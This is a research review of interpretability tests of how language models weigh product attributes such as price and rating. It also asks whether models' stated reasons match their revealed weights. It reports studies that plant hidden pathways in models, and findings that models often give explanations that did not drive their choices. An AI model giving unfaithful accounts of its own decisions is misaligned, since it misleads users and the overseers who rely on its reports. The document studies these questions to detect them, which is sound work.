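If changing an internal weight doesn't change the model's choice, the result is hard to interpret. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steered activations along a probe's direction and found no change in behaviour at any strength. Patching whole activations from one prompt into another did change the answers, at particular layers. Someone who had tried only steering would have concluded that the model doesn't use the information the probe detected.

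A positive control helps distinguish a real null result from a broken experiment. The researcher steers along a direction that should change the answer and checks that it does. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that such a control failed on all 400 items, and draws no causal conclusion from the steering experiment. A negative control is just as useful. The researcher steers with a random vector of the same size, which should have no effect, as in the steering of Gemma's preference vector.

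*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the answer symbols or the contents in multiple-choice prompts to separate components that process the answer letter from those that process the content. In a comparison of headphones, a component that matters only when "A" and "B" are swapped handles the labels. A better candidate for the price comparison is a component that matters when the prices are swapped and the labels stay fixed.

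### Removing an attribute's influence

In the strongest test, the researcher removes the price information from the activation and refits the weights over many pairs. The price weight should go from −3 to 0, while the weights for rating and battery life stay at +4 and +1. For the headphones, the margin should be −0.15 whatever B costs.

The usual way to remove a direction is to subtract the activation's component along it. In the two-number example this deletes price completely and ruins everything else:

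| Attribute | Weight before | Weight after removing the price direction |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −3 | 0 |
| Rating | +4 | +0.25 |
| Battery life | +1 | −0.5 |
| Colour | 0 | +1.5 |

Rating, for instance, shifts the activation by (1.5, 1). Most of that shift lies along the price direction, and removing that direction leaves only (0.25, −0.25), which is worth 0.25 logits. A researcher who checked only the price weight would call the test a success. An activation with thousands of numbers has more room to represent attributes separately. There, the researcher can measure the amount of price with a well-separated probe and subtract only that much of the price shift, which leaves the other attributes unchanged. Still, Takagi and colleagues found overlaps between numerical attributes, which is a good reason to check all the weights every time.

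In other tasks, disabling parts of a model can impair one ability and leave related ones almost intact. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in logical proofs, some of which needed one rule and others several. In one model, they disabled the components that were in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the individual rules involved. Accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent.

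*The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) checks selectivity on product attributes, but its system pairs a text generator with an energy-based model, which is a different kind of network. Changing a product's rating from five to one lowered the average sentiment of the output from 0.845 to about zero, while changing its price from the highest level to the lowest moved sentiment only from 0.539 to 0.525. These results measure the tone of the text, so they do not show how a language model trades price against rating. No published study appears to have run the removal test on the attributes in a language model's own product choices.

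### Points against pain and pleasure

Bianco and Shiller's experiment on Gemma-2-9B-it includes some version of most of these tests. In their game, option 3 earns the most points but may bring pain, and option 2 earns one point less but may bring pleasure.

Their probe separated pain from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layers on, scoring 1.00 against 0.741 for the word count. This gap is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary, because the prompts contain the word "pain" or "pleasure", so a word count could in principle separate them perfectly too. The perfect score also doesn't pass even the first test. The researchers scored the probe on the same prompts they fitted it to, and under those conditions a linear probe with thousands of inputs can separate a few dozen prompts under almost any labels.

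In the preliminary trials, Gemma's choice depended on how the prompt described the pleasure. When the prompt rated the pleasure from 1 to 10, Gemma gave up a point and chose option 2 about 98 percent of the time. When the prompt used phrases such as "very mild" or "extremely intense", Gemma chose option 3 in 99 percent of trials, so no single weight on pleasure predicts both results.

To steer the model, Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts, scaled the difference to length one, and added multiples of it at the last token. Before steering, the logit for "2" was 1.25 higher than the logit for "3".

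| Steering at a strength of 200 | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Pain–pleasure direction, residual stream, layer 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| Pain–pleasure direction, residual stream, layer 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |
| Pain–pleasure direction, attention output, layer 14 | +2.00 | −2.19 |
| Control: direction that separates "2" from "3" in the logits, layer 15 | +49.81 | −59.19 |

The control shifted the margin by a very large amount, which showed that the intervention method worked. The pain–pleasure direction also influenced the choice. At layer 15, adding it raised the probability of "2" over "3" from about 0.78 to 0.90, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. However, low strengths had almost no effect, and at layer 13 the effect reversed. There was also no predicted shift to compare these results with. The strengths came from a fixed grid, and without the natural distance between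 pain and pleasure activations, we can't tell whether a strength of 200 is realistic or extreme. Bianco and Shiller recommend that future work set the strength by how much the activations naturally vary.

The removal results are weaker still. Deleting the pain–pleasure component at layer 15 lowered the margin by 0.125. Overwriting the whole activation there with the average for pain or pleasure prompts left the margin unchanged. Replacing the output of all 16 attention heads at layer 14 with averages opened a gap of 0.188 logits between pleasure and pain prompts. Replacing only head 2 or head 3 opened a gap of 0.063, and replacing only head 0 or head 1 opened none. That fits an effect spread over several heads, but Bianco and Shiller report individual results for only four of the 16. All the margins in the head tests are multiples of a sixteenth of a logit, which looks like rounding in the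 model's arithmetic, so an effect of 0.063 could be one rounding step.

The paper describes layers 14 and 15 as late, but it didn't analyse 26 of Gemma's 42 layers, which may contain sites with stronger effects or the place where the model finally combines points and pain. The experiment supports the claim that pushing the activations along this direction can influence the choice, but it doesn't show how much of Gemma's ordinary response to described pain depends on this direction.

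### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A price circuit that passed all four tests might not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each got every example right with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those in either circuit. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

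Redundancy of this kind can make a removal test misleading. Chen and colleagues found three connections that were enough by themselves for 86.7 percent accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. A researcher who disabled them only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Tests on a price circuit should therefore remove components in groups as well as one at a time.

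The circuit found also depends on the discovery method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings of one method left only 8.6 percent overlap with a reference circuit on a task where a Llama model judges whether one number is greater than another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) addresses a different problem, that a fresh sample of prompts from the same source can produce a different circuit. It presents a more stable method, but also finds that different prompt templates activate different circuits and recommends analysing each template separately. The model may therefore use different circuits for different layouts of product listings.

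The way ties are broken can change the measured overlap between two circuits. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most heavily used attention heads in two versions of their model and got an overlap of 0.666, where 1 would mean identical sets. Many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. Breaking ties at random lowered the overlap to 0.028. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the handling of ties and the overlap expected by chance.

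These findings weaken claims about where a model compares prices more than claims about how much price matters. Two circuits that share almost no connections could both respond to price with a weight of −3. Their weights could also differ, because most of these searches required only the right answer, which many different margins can produce. A stricter target seems to make the circuits more consistent between runs. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another discovery method, on the names task, the lowest overlap between runs was 6.4 percent if the circuit only had to favour the right name and 34 percent if it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. For products, the natural target is the choice margin over a range of prices and ratings.

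### Activations the model never produces

Patching and steering both create activations that didn't come from any prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric example to show how such activations can fall outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Giving a budget headphone the price component of a luxury one could likewise create a combination that doesn't occur naturally.

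Such a mixture is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. But it is misleading if that part activates a pathway that ordinary prompts never use, because the intervention may then produce the expected answer through that pathway instead of the one the model normally uses.

To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them. Distributed alignment search, the procedure behind most of the directions in the Qwen number circuit, was very good at finding the pathways. In a task on choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of its successful interventions worked mainly through planted pathways, provided these pushed individual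 neurons outside their normal range.

One safeguard is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones, though Liu and Chen found a distance measure of this type unreliable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, flags patches beyond a set distance and treats them as suspect if they also have a sizeable effect. The score for Liu and Chen's measure in detecting wrong-route successes, where 0.5 is guessing, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks. The distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing on the pronoun task in every model, because the misleading interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

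Their own test forces neurons later in the network back into the range they occupy in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of range. It did much worse when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, and a refined version helped in some models but not others. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen also changed the search to penalize unnatural activity in later layers. The share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 percent, though the success rate also fell somewhat. Grant and colleagues' remedy, an extra training term that keeps altered activations near natural ones, reduced the divergence in a model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy.

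The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions appeared to depend on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred a search in Qwen2.5-7B from using the main directions in the activation, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. The check behind these figures missed almost all the planted pathways that kept neurons in range, so the true rates could be higher. For a price weight, the safest course is to copy activations between real prompts that differ only in price, and to steer activations no further than real prices move them.

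### Models that outsiders cannot open

Estimating and testing an internal weight requires a model whose activations the researcher can record and change. Companies that sell access to closed models give outsiders only the text of the answer and sometimes token probabilities. An outsider can vary the prices in a prompt and fit revealed weights, but can't estimate an internal weight, steer along it or remove it. The company can run these tests itself, but everyone else must rely on what it reports or get access to the activations.

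The alternative is to study an open model and hope that the closed one works the same way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks principles for deciding when that assumption is justified. Components in two models might correspond in their function, their depth, the stage of training at which they appear, the parts they connect to, or the region of the weights they occupy. A finding may carry over in some of these respects but not others. Trott looked at attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at nearly the same stage of training in every model, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more.

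By that standard, a researcher might use the circuit in Qwen to decide what kind of component to look for in a closed shopping model, but not to predict which head it will be. The weights are even less likely to transfer to another model. In Kireyev's estimates, the dollar value of a review point differed severalfold even among GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions.

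## How well the model's stated reasons match its weights

Even with a closed model, researchers can test whether its stated reasons are faithful by asking it why it recommended a product and comparing its answer with attribute weights fitted to its choices.

The way to check a model's stated reasons depends on their form. After recommending headphone A, a model might give a number for each attribute, and these numbers should match its revealed weights. It might instead name price as the most important attribute, which is a claim about one choice and should match the deciding attribute. Or it might write a paragraph that mentions the low price and the long battery life. Written reasoning is the hardest to score, because mentioning an attribute doesn't show how much it mattered, and a model can mention an attribute that had no effect on its choice.

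### A number for each attribute

Plunkett and colleagues tested numerical reports of attribute weights by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of decision, with options that differed on five attributes. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. They drew each character's weights at random between −100 and +100 and used them to generate 50 choices per character. The training data included these choices but not the weights.

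The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted weights to them by logistic regression. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to imagine making a choice for the character and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They averaged ten reports per character. The model couldn't see its own choices when it wrote these reports, so it couldn't infer the weights from them.

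In a second round of training, the researchers taught the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the random weights they had intended as the correct ones, rather than the fitted weights, because otherwise a model might have improved just by learning to report where its original preferences had survived the first round.

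Finally, the models chose for 100 new characters, including Jean Valjean, who had to pick a cereal. The training had given them no preferences for these characters, so their choices reflected what they already assumed about them. Practice on the original characters improved these reports too:

| Correlation between stated and revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
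| Instilled preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Untrained model's reports against the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

### What guessing could explain

The intended weights were random, so a model that had fully adopted them couldn't guess them from what most buyers want. But the fitted weights didn't match the intended ones perfectly, and the differences may reflect common sense, which would let a model guess part of its weights correctly.

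The last row of the table tests this possibility. The untrained models had the same background knowledge but never learned the characters' preferences. Their reports were almost uncorrelated with the weights the trained models used, so common sense explains very little of the 0.54 and 0.50.

The same argument doesn't work for the native preferences. The model's weights for these come from its own beliefs about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, and a guess about what matters to him would draw on the same beliefs, so the 0.46 and 0.40 could come partly or entirely from guessing. The rise to about 0.70 is harder to explain this way, because the practice examples contained only random weights and nothing about cereal. But they also showed the models what a report should look like, including how often a weight should be negative, and learning to use the scale better could have improved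 their guesses. Ordinary product recommendations also depend on native preferences, so an accurate report about them is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than one about Macbeth's condos.

A model could also reach a high correlation without reporting the sizes of its weights accurately. Suppose it reported +50 for every attribute it said it favoured and −50 for every attribute it said it disliked. If it got every sign right, its reports would have a correlation of about 0.87 with weights spread evenly between −100 and +100. Getting 81 percent of the signs right would give 0.54, and 93 percent would give 0.74, if mistakes were equally likely for large and small weights. Shoppers already know the signs for headphones and would want to know how much price counts relative to rating. A correlation pooled over all characters and attributes doesn't measure how accurately the models report that.

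Reported weights may also differ from the intended ones because the attribute ranges are unstated. The intended weights apply to attribute values that the researchers had put on a common scale. If a model's report is based on a different range of ceiling heights, it can look wrong even when it describes the trade-offs correctly.

### Naming the most important attribute

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. The options were drugs, public policies or software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. A drug, for instance, was rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The shared three-level scale largely removes the problem of unstated ranges.

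The researchers tested four language models, each in a thinking and a non-thinking setting. For every combination of language model, setting and subject, they fitted the linear choice model to 4,800 responses and tested it on 1,200 responses to new problems. They defined the deciding attribute as the one that most favours the option the linear model predicts, which isn't always the option the language model chose. The table averages their results over the three subjects.

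| Model | Setting | Fitted model predicts the choice | Named attribute matches the deciding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Non-thinking | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| | Thinking | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | Non-thinking | 82.6% | 47.8% |
| | Thinking | 80.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Non-thinking | 83.4% | 60.3% |
| | Thinking | 81.5% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Non-thinking | 77.1% | 56.3% |
| | Thinking | 65.3% | 43.6% |
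| All | | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The fitted weights predicted the choices better than two simpler rules did. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2 percent of the choices, and one that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4 percent.

The gap between 80.4 and 61.0 percent makes the models' stated reasons look less accurate than they are, because of how Freedman and Toni define the deciding attribute. If the fitted model predicts B but the language model chooses A, the deciding attribute favours B. A language model that explains its choice by an attribute favouring A then can't match the deciding attribute, even if its explanation is accurate. This happens in up to 19.6 percent of cases. If models always name an attribute that favours their own choice, the agreement in the remaining cases is 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76 percent. The same calculation gives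 a range from 58 percent for GPT-5-nano without thinking to 91 percent for GPT-5-mini with thinking.

Thinking improved the match in all three subjects for three of the models and worsened it in all three for Ministral. Ministral's thinking version is a separately trained model whose choices are harder to predict, which explains much of the drop.

Freedman and Toni also checked whether models name attributes arbitrarily. They replaced a drug's durability with an attribute that shouldn't matter, either the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named the irrelevant attribute in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of cases, and it decided the choice in 1.1 to 1.6 percent. This rules out random naming but not plausible guessing, which would also leave out the irrelevant attribute.

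In a fresh conversation, the researchers had each model score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was in a given pair. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring attribute was the deciding one 61.3 percent of the time, almost the same rate as for the attribute the model named. An attribute on which the two options are equal contributes nothing to the choice, but in three of the eight combinations of model and setting, about 88 percent of such attributes scored above zero. Those scores apparently mixed an attribute's contribution to the choice with its weight, which is how important it is in general.

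### Could the fitted weights be wrong?

When the model's report and a fitted weight disagree, the report may be right, because weights fitted to a limited number of choices contain random error. This error also lowers the correlation between the fitted weights and the model's reports.

In the experiment on the 100 characters, most of the inaccuracy must be in the reports, because random error in the fitted weights can explain only part of it. That error would also have lowered the correlation between the fitted and the intended weights, which was still 0.84 for GPT-4o. If the error is unrelated to both the reports and the intended weights, it can't have reduced a correlation to less than 0.84 times its true value. With perfectly measured weights, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.54 between reported and fitted weights would therefore be at most 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. The same calculation raises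 GPT-4o-mini's 0.50 to at most 0.57.

Error in the weights matters more when the model names a single attribute as its reason. Price contributes +0.60 to the choice of headphone A, and battery life contributes +0.25. If the weight on battery life were 2.5 instead of 1, its contribution would be about 0.63, and it would replace price as the deciding attribute. The closer the two largest contributions are, the smaller the error needed to reverse their order.

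Freedman and Toni sorted their cases by this gap, this time using the option the language model had chosen. The named attribute differed from the deciding one in 42.0 percent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0 percent in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches are therefore near-ties, in which the fitted order could be wrong or either attribute would be a reasonable answer. These explanations are less plausible for the mismatches in the quarter with the largest gaps.

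The linear formula might also describe the choices poorly. To check, the researchers fitted two more flexible models. One allowed the difference between low and high to count for more or less than twice the difference between low and medium. The other estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. Agreement with the named attribute hardly changed, at 60.9 and 60.5 percent, and on the three main subjects both models gave the same deciding attribute as the linear one in at least 92 percent of cases. So the shape of the formula isn't responsible for the mismatches, although this check wouldn't detect an influence that all three models leave out.

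The best evidence comes from changing the prompt. For three combinations of model and subject, the researchers took the 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason was not the one that decided its choice. They either removed one of these two attributes from the descriptions or set it to medium for both options.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed when applied to the deciding attribute | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
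|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

In these cases, the fitted weights usually predicted what would change the model's choice better than its report did. If the mismatches were only errors in the fitted weights, the attribute the model named should have had the larger effect. Some of the changes are probably noise, since the model's choice differed about 27 percent of the time between two responses to reordered or resampled versions of the same problem. This noise makes it hard to say how much the named attribute mattered, but it should affect both columns about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

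In another experiment, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B compared cybersecurity plans for a hospital on six attributes. The fitted weights predicted 84.7 percent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's, while the attribute the model named matched the deciding one in 64.4 and 56.0 percent of cases, respectively. The stated reasons were also less stable than the choices. Setting GPT-5-mini's most influential attribute to medium for both plans changed its choice 23.8 percent of the time and the attribute it named 43.0 percent of the time.

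Poor measurement of the attributes could also create a false mismatch. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. The two had almost no relation when the study measured the attributes by features of the text, but a positive relation when it used other participants' perceptions of the same attributes. Price and battery life don't have this problem, because the listing gives the numbers. But a model's stated reason for choosing a pair of headphones, such as build quality, might be accurate even if the researcher's measure of build quality doesn't predict the model's choices.

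### What models mention in their reasoning

Models often explain a choice without giving a number or naming one main reason. Plunkett and colleagues point out that most tests of written reasoning check whether a model mentions the major influences on its answer unprompted. A model could fail such a test and still report an influence correctly when asked about it.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with how much each attribute affected those choices. Twelve models each recommended one of five invented hotels and gave a reason. The researchers randomised each hotel's attributes and its place in the list. A top guest rating raised the probability of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0 points.

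The rank correlation between stated reasons and measured effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. There were only about eight attributes to rank, so a correlation of 0.59 could easily be chance. The number of reviews raised the probability of a recommendation by 8.3 points, and being first in the list was worth about $12 a night, but the models named neither as a reason. They also cited the hotel's brand too often, given that belonging to a chain lowered the probability by 1.8 points. The overall pattern was the same whether the model wrote its reason before or after its choice.

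Cherep and colleagues had their shopping agents write down their thoughts and keep notes at every step. They then used GPT-4o to record from these texts which factors the agents mentioned and which ones decided the purchase. The mentions broadly matched each factor's effect on the agents' choices. From those choices, the researchers had inferred that the agents went by rating first, then price, then any persuasive sentence on the page. This rule was harder to find in the texts.

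This match is weak evidence of faithfulness. The agents had instructions to note everything they might need before leaving a page, so they would write down the price and rating even if neither affected their choice. GPT-4o had separate instructions not to count an attribute as decisive if it was the same for both products. In trials with equal ratings, this alone ensures that its verdict fits the experiment.

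GPT-4o sorted the factors into price, rating, persuasive sentence and "other", with no category for position. But GPT-4.1 Nano was 88.8 percentage points more likely to choose the product it viewed first, while price and rating had no detectable effect on its choices. Explaining its purchases by price and rating would therefore be wrong, even if the explanation sounded sensible. Cherep and colleagues trust the experiments more than the written reasoning. They also suspect that GPT-4o misread some of the reasoning, because it put so many factors under "other".

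Their trials with equal prices and ratings would make a stricter test. In those trials, adding a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product made GPT-4o, as the shopping agent, 62.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. Little else consistently distinguished the two products, so faithful reasoning would have to mention the sentence.

Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, tested whether the reasons a model cites are relevant at all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read 28 facts about a customer's history with a grocery item, such as how often they had bought it and how long ago. Each model estimated how likely the customer was to buy the item in their next order, cited exactly three of the facts and wrote an explanation. The researchers then gave two separate ranking programs, trained on past purchases, typical values in place of the cited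 facts and measured how much worse the programs predicted what customers bought next.

On a company's private data, masking the facts GPT-4o cited lowered one program's ranking score by 0.059, compared with 0.019 for random facts and 0.126 for facts selected by an analysis of the program itself. But on one of the two public datasets, masking GPT-4o's facts slightly improved the ranking.

Cao and colleagues also compared 3,599 explanations with the facts they cited and found that the numbers in the text were correct 99.6 percent of the time. But an explanation can describe the cited facts accurately even if the model didn't use them. The masking test doesn't show whether the model used them, because it removes the facts from other programs and never checks whether the language model's own estimate changes. Cao and colleagues say the test doesn't reveal the model's internal reasoning. To test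 whether the model used the facts, a researcher would need to remove them from its prompt and see whether its estimate changed, much as Freedman and Toni did with attributes.

Written reasoning can still be useful without being faithful. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) check whether a response follows the user's requirements, for example whether it has narrowed "SUV or minivan" to "SUV only". They don't treat the text as a record of the model's computation. They also warn that asking for reasoning in a set structure may change the recommendation, in which case the reasons describe a different choice from the one the model would otherwise have made.

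### How accurately people report their weights

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people know why they make their choices. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are mostly unaware of the causes and construct plausible reasons afterwards. Choice blindness experiments support this view. Participants pick the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes then shows them the other face as if they had chosen it, and they explain why it is the more attractive one. *People confabulate with high confidence* links such invented explanations to decisions with weak internal support. Language models are partly similar in that they name the wrong attribute more often when no single attribute's contribution stands out.

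In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people can often report their weights well. Participants made 100 choices between options that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

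Plunkett and colleagues give about 0.80 as the highest human correlation, although one of the home studies reached 0.86, and conclude that models that have practiced reporting are about as accurate as people. The comparison is rough. The human figures are averages of a separate correlation for each person, while the model figures are correlations over 500 weights pooled from 100 characters. People also reported on their own preferences after making 100 choices they could remember, while the models reported on a character's preferences without seeing any choices. The fairest comparison is probably with the models' native preferences, for which the correlations before practice were only 0.46 and 0.40.

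Accurate reports can also look inaccurate when researchers assume the wrong model of choice. In the human study, only 40 percent of participants weighed and added up all the attributes, and the rest used simpler rules. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several possible methods to each person's choices. They argue that earlier studies probably misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone added up weighted attributes. The same mistake is possible with shopping agents that respond mainly to which product has the higher rating. Even if such an agent described its rule correctly, the description would not match the weights from a linear regression.

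Morris and colleagues tested whether people simply infer their weights from what they chose. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate estimates of the weights. Participants reported their own weights more accurately than the observers estimated them, which suggests that participants had some information beyond their visible choices. The untrained GPT-4o is a weaker comparison because it never saw Macbeth's choices. Its results show that common sense isn't enough to report the weights, but a model that had read all 50 of Macbeth's training choices might have estimated them as accurately as the trained model did.

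## Whether the choice and the explanation share an internal cause

A model trained on Macbeth's choices may describe his preferences accurately without using that description when it chooses. Suppose the training examples favour condos with low ceilings. Training could change how the model chooses between condos and separately teach it that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The stated weight would match the revealed weight because both came from the same examples. But that knowledge would not influence the choice, so the report would be faithful without being grounded.

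### Two routes to an accurate report

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. Researchers usually test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. In causal bypassing, the intervention that changes the state also changes the report, but through a path that doesn't involve the state. One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to take risks. If training also stored the sentence "I am risk-seeking", the model would keep repeating it even if it stopped favoring risky options.

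If a researcher deletes the prices from a comparison of headphones, the model may change its choice and also stop citing price. This wouldn't prove that the choice and the explanation share an internal cause, because each could depend on the prompt separately.

The distinction matters most when the weights change. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, GPT-4.1's price weight grew more than fivefold when the model was told in the prompt that the user was price sensitive. A stored description of the default weight would be badly wrong in that case, but a report with the same internal cause as the choice could follow the change. For the same reason, Morris and Plunkett expect grounded reports to stay accurate more often in situations unlike the training data.

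A report that draws on stored knowledge can still share a cause with the choice. A model might store the fact that noise matters to Gregor Samsa, then use it both to choose a washing machine for him and to describe his taste. Deleting the fact would change both. That report is grounded in the sense used here, even though the model hasn't observed itself choosing. Researchers can't distinguish this arrangement from one with two separate stores using choices and reports alone, so the correlations found by Plunkett and colleagues don't settle whether the two share a cause.

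### What an outsider could work out

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed that a self-report counts as introspection if a causal chain leads from the internal state to the report. In their example, a model writes a sentence and infers from it whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Some researchers ask for more than a causal link.

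Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. A patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever would count as introspecting. They require privileged self-access, meaning that the model learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same or less computation.

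In a test of the temperature example, four GPT and Gemini models almost always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. When asked to judge the temperature behind a sentence, the models did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models, and none beat chance. Temperature is a hard case for introspection, however, because it is applied only after the model has computed its logits, so it can affect the model's later computation only through the text already sampled.

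The easiest way for an outsider to measure attribute weights is to collect choices and fit a regression. Plunkett and colleagues used fewer reports than choices, although each report was longer. An outsider could also guess the weights. Guessing fails for randomly assigned preferences, but for ordinary tastes in headphones, a guess might be as good as the shopping model's own report. The model would then have no privileged access by this definition, even if its report were fully grounded, so privileged access and grounding need separate tests.

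### Reports that become accurate late in training

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for grounding in the model's computation. They repeat the experiment with 100 fictional characters on open Qwen3 models, which they train on choices and never on reports. They keep the original model fixed and train only a low-rank adapter, a set of small matrices that add a correction to the output of each linear layer, so they can remove the learned preferences layer by layer or strengthen them gradually.

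For each character, they fit revealed weights to the model's probabilities of answering "A" in 16 choices and average the stated weights from 24 separate reports. Decision performance is the correlation between the revealed weights and the weights the training was meant to instil. Report faithfulness is again the correlation between the revealed and stated weights. Both measures are averaged across characters.

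Qwen3-32B learned to choose correctly well before it could describe its preferences. At checkpoint 1000, an early saved copy of the model, decision performance was 0.82 but faithfulness was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

Random error in the revealed weights can't explain the low early figure of 0.25. By the argument used earlier for GPT-4o, perfect measurement would raise it to at most about 0.25 / 0.82, or 0.30. The delay may depend on the training settings, because the researchers picked this run's settings from 15 random combinations, using the average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. It also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When the researchers let the same checkpoints do so, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training.

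Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't develop faithful reports. Before training, every model above the smallest size had some faithfulness, probably because common sense informed both its choices and its reports. Training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones. In the comparison of model sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its initial faithfulness. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative scores, meaning their reports tended to point the wrong way. Random guessing would score about zero, so something must have pushed the reports away from the truth. Atkinson and colleagues can only speculate about what it was.

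### The preference moves to earlier layers

To find where the two checkpoints differ, the researchers removed the adapter from some of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers. In one series of tests, they removed it from the first layer up to a given layer, and in the other, they removed it from every layer after a given one. They noted the layer at which decision performance, or the match between stated and intended weights, was halfway between its values at the two ends of the series. These halfway points came five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint.

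Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it appears early enough in the network. A preference that acts in later layers could still affect whether the model answers "A" or "B", but it would appear too late for the model to report it. Comparing two checkpoints from one training run can't establish this, because the later checkpoint had more training of every kind.

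In a second experiment, the researchers controlled where the preference could form. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and its reports didn't become faithful when the researchers trained adapters on all of them. They then trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With 10, 15 or 20, the reports became much more faithful, and decision performance still reached at least 0.75. Fewer trainable parameters could have caused this, so they also trained only the later layers, and faithfulness was about zero or negative. This is the best evidence that location matters, because the researchers controlled it. It doesn't explain why the preference moved earlier in the larger model without this intervention.

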